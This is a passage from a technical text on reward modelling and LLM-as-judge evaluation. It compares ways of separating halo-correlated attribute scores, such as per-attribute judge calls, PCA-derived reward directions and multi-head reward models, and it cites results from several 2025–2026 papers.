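The simplest remedy is to ask about each attribute in a separate call to the judge. In Sunkavalli's test with six inexpensive judges, this cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. The axes keep their ordinary meaning, but the method requires one call per attribute instead of one for all of them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for the same reason. Separate calls also prevent what *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria it scores at the same time. But the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so polish can still influence every score. When Feuer and colleagues tried separate scoring, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed the same.

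Subtracting the common factor removes more of the overlap but changes what the axes mean. In the invented run, subtracting each checkpoint's average rating leaves scores of (0, 0), (0.75, −0.75) and (1.25, −1.25), which reveals the trade-off. But a checkpoint that had truly gained 3.5 on helpfulness and 1.0 on harmlessness would also score (1.25, −1.25). The new axes show only how helpful or harmless a model is relative to its average rating. The two scores always sum to zero, so no model can dominate another and every model is on the front. This adjustment suits Chen and colleagues' question of whether people distinguish attributes, but it can't show which model is better.

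Another approach is to learn the axes from data. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, started from about 550,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers with no attribute labels. A frozen language model or reward model turned each answer into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, and they took the difference for each pair:

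$$z = \phi(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{rejected}})$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction $w$ defines a reward model with score $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$.

The leading direction had the best overall accuracy, so it resembles general quality. Some later directions matched specific attributes. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model as the base, one direction picked the more humorous answer 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model. Luo and colleagues found this direction by testing the top 100, but luck can't explain the result, because the best of 100 useless directions would be expected to reach only about 64% on about 80 test pairs.

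These axes are harder to interpret because each direction is named afterwards, for whichever test it does well on. The humour direction was also one of the two best for user-friendliness, so a model could score higher on "humour" by becoming friendlier. Someone also has to decide which end of a direction is good, because the analysis doesn't determine it. With a Llama base model, different directions were best for humour, so fronts drawn from the two base models wouldn't share an axis. Safety did not get a clear axis of its own. With Llama, the best direction for safety was the general-quality one, so a plot of safety against quality would use the same axis twice.

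Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, kept named attributes but trained them together with an overall score. Their reward model has one shared body and two outputs. One learns from chosen and rejected answers, and the other learns to predict the five HelpSteer2 ratings. Attribute ratings are scarce, but the plentiful preference data improves the features used to predict them. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

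They also prove that, under their assumptions, the average attribute score has a floor that rises with the overall score:

$$\bar{r}_{\text{attributes}} \ge c\, r_{\text{overall}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. The proof assumes that the overall and attribute scores are positively related on balance, which may not hold for harmlessness if people prefer answers that comply with risky requests. The floor applies only to the average, so one attribute can still collapse. Because the attribute scores share their features with the overall score, they are less useful as an independent check on it.

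None of these methods can show whether a rise on two axes is a real improvement or a halo effect. Testing that requires answers whose attributes someone has assessed independently. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that varies such attributes across comparable prompts. For harmlessness, a researcher could add one dangerous step to a polished answer and leave the rest unchanged. If annotators or judges can tell the attributes apart, the harmlessness rating should fall sharply and the fluency rating should hardly change.
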